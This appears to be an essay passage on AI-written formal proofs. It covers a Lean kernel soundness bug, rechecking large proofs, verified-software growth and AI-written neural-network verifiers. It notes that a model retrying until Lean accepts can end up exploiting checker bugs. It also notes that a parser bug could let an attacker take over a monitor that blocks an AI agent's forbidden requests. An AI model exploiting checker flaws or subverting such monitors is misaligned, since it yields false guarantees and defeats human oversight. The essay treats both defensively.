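Retrying is harmless only if the checker is sound. Kleppmann considered it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a checker, because the checking program is small. But in August 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, published a post-mortem on a soundness bug in Lean's kernel, the core that checks every proof. Such a bug is serious because any statement follows from a single false theorem. For example, multiplying both sides of 0 = 1 by $n$ gives 0 = $n$, so all numbers are equal.

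AI makes such bugs more dangerous. A model that retries until Lean accepts its proof is in effect searching for anything Lean will accept, including an invalid proof that exploits a bug. If Lean accepted one in every million invalid proofs, a mathematician who submitted a thousand of them would probably never get one accepted, while AI agents that submitted ten million would get about ten accepted. Real bugs are not triggered at random, and a persistent search may find them sooner than this example suggests.

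The bug does not invalidate every earlier Lean proof, because users can recheck them with the repaired kernel. They can also use an independently written checker, which is unlikely to have the same bug. Keles reports that Comparator, a tool that checks a finished Lean proof against a separate statement of the theorem, is becoming standard for new proofs.

Rechecking the longest proofs takes a powerful computer. Anthropic's machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. According to Xena, Buzzard's own computer soon ran out of memory while rechecking it, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

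### More code and faster proofs

AI also writes much more code that needs checking. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, gives this as one reason for the new interest in proof, because programmers understand AI-written code less well than their own. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of software tenfold and the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold. The verified share, which was almost zero, would then have grown a hundredfold.

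Keles concludes that AI has already made formal verification mainstream. The evidence includes many new companies, keen interest from the makers of leading programming tools and, in Gavran's account, a sharp rise in Google searches. These are good evidence of interest, but they do not show how much of the software in daily use has been formally verified. Kleppmann's prediction about cost looks right so far, but his prediction about widespread use is harder to judge.

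De Moura has argued that proofs that are easy to produce could speed up development instead of slowing it down. Companies that make aircraft, cars and medical devices can spend years collecting evidence for approval, and proofs could replace some of that work. The aviation committee's missed deadlines suggest that approval may stay slow even if the evidence arrives sooner.

Inside a company, proofs can save time more directly. The Verified Garbage team writes everything in assembly language, which runs fast but is hard for people to review. They can try any optimisation, however complicated, because the proof will fail if the optimisation changes the result or makes the running time depend on a secret. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that proof work on the Monad blockchain revealed ways to make it faster and bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed.

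Cryptography suits formal verification unusually well because its algorithms have precise published definitions that seldom change. A team that redesigns an online shop every week has no such definition to prove its code against. The case for verification is stronger for security-critical code. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI could let developers rule out whole kinds of weakness instead of rushing to patch them one by one, which is far more optimistic than the results of the company's 2025 trial.

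### When AI writes the verifier

AI can also write tools for checking neural networks. Claude wrote most of Stony Brook University's Vibecheck in about two months, and the tool came second in VNN-COMP 2026. Ladner and colleagues list no outside licence for Vibecheck, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, needed a commercial optimiser for some benchmarks. Stony Brook's older verifier, nnenum, came eleventh, though it ran without a GPU.

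The proof-writing loop is reliable because Lean rejects a proof if Claude makes a mistake in it. Vibecheck has no such safeguard. Claude wrote the code that determines what counts as proved, so a mistake in that code can produce a false guarantee. Vibecheck's second place suggests that the competition's organisers caught few errors, since wrong answers carry a heavy penalty, but they have no direct way to check a proof.

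ACT, another entrant, tests for such faults by running networks on sample inputs and checking that the results stay within the bounds it has calculated. These tests may expose an unsound rule, but they cannot show that every rule is sound. It would be safer to have AI prove each bounding rule sound in Lean, or to have the verifier produce proofs that a separate program can check.

The first sound verifier for transformers appeared almost three years after the architecture, so Vibecheck's two months looks very fast. The comparison favors AI, though, because Vibecheck came after a decade of published methods for similar networks. Still, if AI can write a rule for a new operator together with a proof that the rule is sound, the wait for verifiers to support new operators could shrink to weeks or even days.

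Vibecheck has done less to close the size gap. It solved slightly fewer instances than the best existing tool, on the same small networks. Each undecided ReLU can still double the number of cases to check, however quickly the verifier is written, although AI might discover better methods.

Proofs about libexpat or Signal also do not show how a language model will answer a question, and neither do proofs about the software that runs the model. Fonseca mentions SF-Tensor, a start-up that is describing a low-level language for Nvidia's chips in Lean to prove programs for those chips correct. Such a proof could show that a chip multiplies a network's weights as intended, but it would be equally valid whether the network gives good or dangerous advice.

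For now, AI-written proofs probably help more with the software around a model than with the model itself. A monitor that blocks an AI agent's forbidden requests must first parse them, and a buffer overflow in the parsing library could let an attacker take over the monitor. AI can now prove that such a library has no buffer overflows, and could redo the proof when the library changes. People still have to decide which requests the monitor should block.
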